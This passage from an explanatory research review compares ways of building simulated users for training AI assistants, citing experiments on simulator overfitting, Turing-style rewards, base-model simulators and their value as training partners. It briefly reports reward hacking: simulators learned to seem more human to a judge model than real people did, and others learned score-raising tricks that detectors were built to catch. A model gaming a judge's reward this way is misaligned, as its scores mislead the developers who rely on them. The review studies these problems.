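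The decline was clearest in the retail tasks, where the first assistant's score with GPT-4.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training updates and then dropped sharply. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not drop, so the assistant evidently still knew how to process a return. It had come to depend on something about its training partner, as the corridor helper depended on a partner who usually steps right.

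The same assistant got worse with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user but held steady with DeepSeek-V3.2. This is stronger evidence than the higher training reward, which proves little by itself because a predictable customer is probably easier to serve. A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have seen no reason to stop training, but testing with GPT-4.1 could have led them to keep the version from step 600.

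The experiment involved no people and doesn't show which habit the assistant had learned to exploit. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the experiment would have missed any habit common to both simulators, as happened with the telephone callers of 2005. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models as users, along with personas and interruptions. Their main result, a success rate of 79.5% for a fully trained assistant, also comes from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. That assistant had trained in the more varied setting, which should make the figure more trustworthy, but testing it with another user would have been a better check.

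### Training a simulator to pass as a person

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce the message a person wrote, although that person could have written many others. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding any message that could pass for that person's. The idea comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge can't tell it from a human.

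Their simulator, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, reads some of a person's earlier messages and writes the next one. A much larger judge model compares it with the message the person really wrote and gives a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A message that the judge can't tell from the real one scores 4 and gets a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all get 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because the simulator had learned in early trials to seem more human to the judge than the real person did, a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

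Next, 360 people saw pairs of messages and were asked which one the real user had written. The table shows how often they chose the simulated message, so 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Simulator's training | Chat messages | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Rewarded for passing as the person | 57% | 50% |

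For chat, the new reward was significantly better than both alternatives. But 57% is above chance, so people mistook the simulated message for the real one more often than they identified the real one correctly. The ceiling was meant to prevent this, though here the judges were human. Perhaps the simulator writes what people expect from a user, while real users are sometimes odd. In one example, the real person suddenly changed the subject, and every simulator stayed on the old one. An assistant needs practice with such changes, but a simulator that learns to seem typical may leave them out.

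Wang and colleagues judged single messages and did not train an assistant with their simulator. A simulated user who sounds natural in each message could still give away too much over a whole conversation, or never lose patience. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore measures naturalness and outcomes separately. Its method turns a recorded conversation into a description of the customer, has a simulator use that description to attempt the same task, and checks whether the assistant succeeds in the same cases. When both attempts fail, it also checks whether the assistant, the user or the surrounding system was at fault in each. This is stricter than comparing success rates, because an assistant could complete 64 of 100 tasks with people and 64 with a simulator, but fail on a different 36 tasks with each.

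#### Starting from a model that isn't an assistant

Another approach is to simulate users with base models, which have learned to continue text but not to be helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues for this because assistant training makes models write alike. But base models don't seem to be enough on their own. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, two pretrained Qwen models made the tasks too hard, lowering the assistant's success rate by about 15 and 16 points. The leading models had made the tasks too easy by a slightly larger margin.

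*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) further trained base models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public collections. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 26.9 to 41.1 out of 100 on 23 tests of human-like behaviour, and reinforcement learning on the individual tests improved it further. The finished model scored 93.2 for reactions on the User-Sim Index, which several of the same researchers had created, compared with 93.5 for people. However, reactions are one of the index's six scores, and that score is based on only three kinds of wording.

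OdysSim also found that simulators trained on rewards from a judge model learned tricks that raised their scores, and it describes detectors built to catch them. Assistants have the same problem, and a simulator that has learned such tricks may pass on its peculiarities to every assistant that practises with it.

### Does a more human simulator train a better assistant?

Most of this work measures either how closely simulators resemble people or how well assistants perform after training with simulators. The table includes two earlier experiments that measured both to some extent.

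| Study | Likeness to people | Value as a training partner | Who tested the trained helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, customer service | Yes | No | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, *OdysSim* | Yes | No | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | Yes | Two language models |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Minecraft | Yes | Yes | Eight simulated builders; people tried one helper |
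| Suh and colleagues, chat | In part | Yes | 283 people and several simulators |
| Phan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nine language models |

A simulated user that is more like people does not necessarily train a better helper. In Minecraft, the builder that predicted people best did not train the best helper. In chat, Suh and colleagues got a better assistant by training with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat than with an assistant model role-playing a user, yet UserLM, a similar simulator, scores 9 points lower than GPT-4o on the User-Sim Index. The two chat results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to choose a training partner by its index score alone.

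A simulator can also become more useful without evidence that it has become more humanlike. Zeng and colleagues changed theirs only by making it choose words more randomly, and the assistant coped better with an unfamiliar user. Similarly, in the kitchen experiments, noise provided some of the benefit expected from human recordings.

Phan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that simulated users can resemble people. They trained simulators on human conversations and on a collection in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Naous and colleagues had to use Gemini to infer such thoughts. Phan and colleagues also identified 13 awkward habits in their collection of reports, such as judging the assistant by a standard the user never mentioned, adding new demands one at a time, and not answering a clarifying question. They then trained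 the simulator in customer-support conversations, rewarding it for showing these habits naturally, at the right time and without contradicting the facts of the case.

The 9-billion-parameter version beat leading general-purpose models on four tests of likeness to human users, including the User-Sim Index. Phan and colleagues then froze it and used it to train an assistant in eight environments. They trained a second assistant with GPT-5.5 as the user. The assistant trained with the purpose-built simulator did better with all nine users in the test, none of which it had trained with.

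The assistant improved further when its training also used the simulator's private thoughts. After each reply, a coach model turned the simulated user's thought and next message into advice on what the user had needed. The training program used this advice to correct the assistant's wording in detail, in addition to using a reward for the task. The finished assistant receives only the conversation, and again did better with all nine users.

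The more humanlike simulator trained the better assistant in this experiment, but it was also the more difficult user. It withheld answers and kept adding demands, which gave the assistant harder practice than GPT-5.5 did, and harder practice might help whether or not people behave that way. Suh and colleagues had similarly found that practice with a difficult user carried over to easy ones. Comparing the purpose-built simulator with one that is equally difficult, but in ways that people are not, would show how much of the improvement comes from its resemblance to people.
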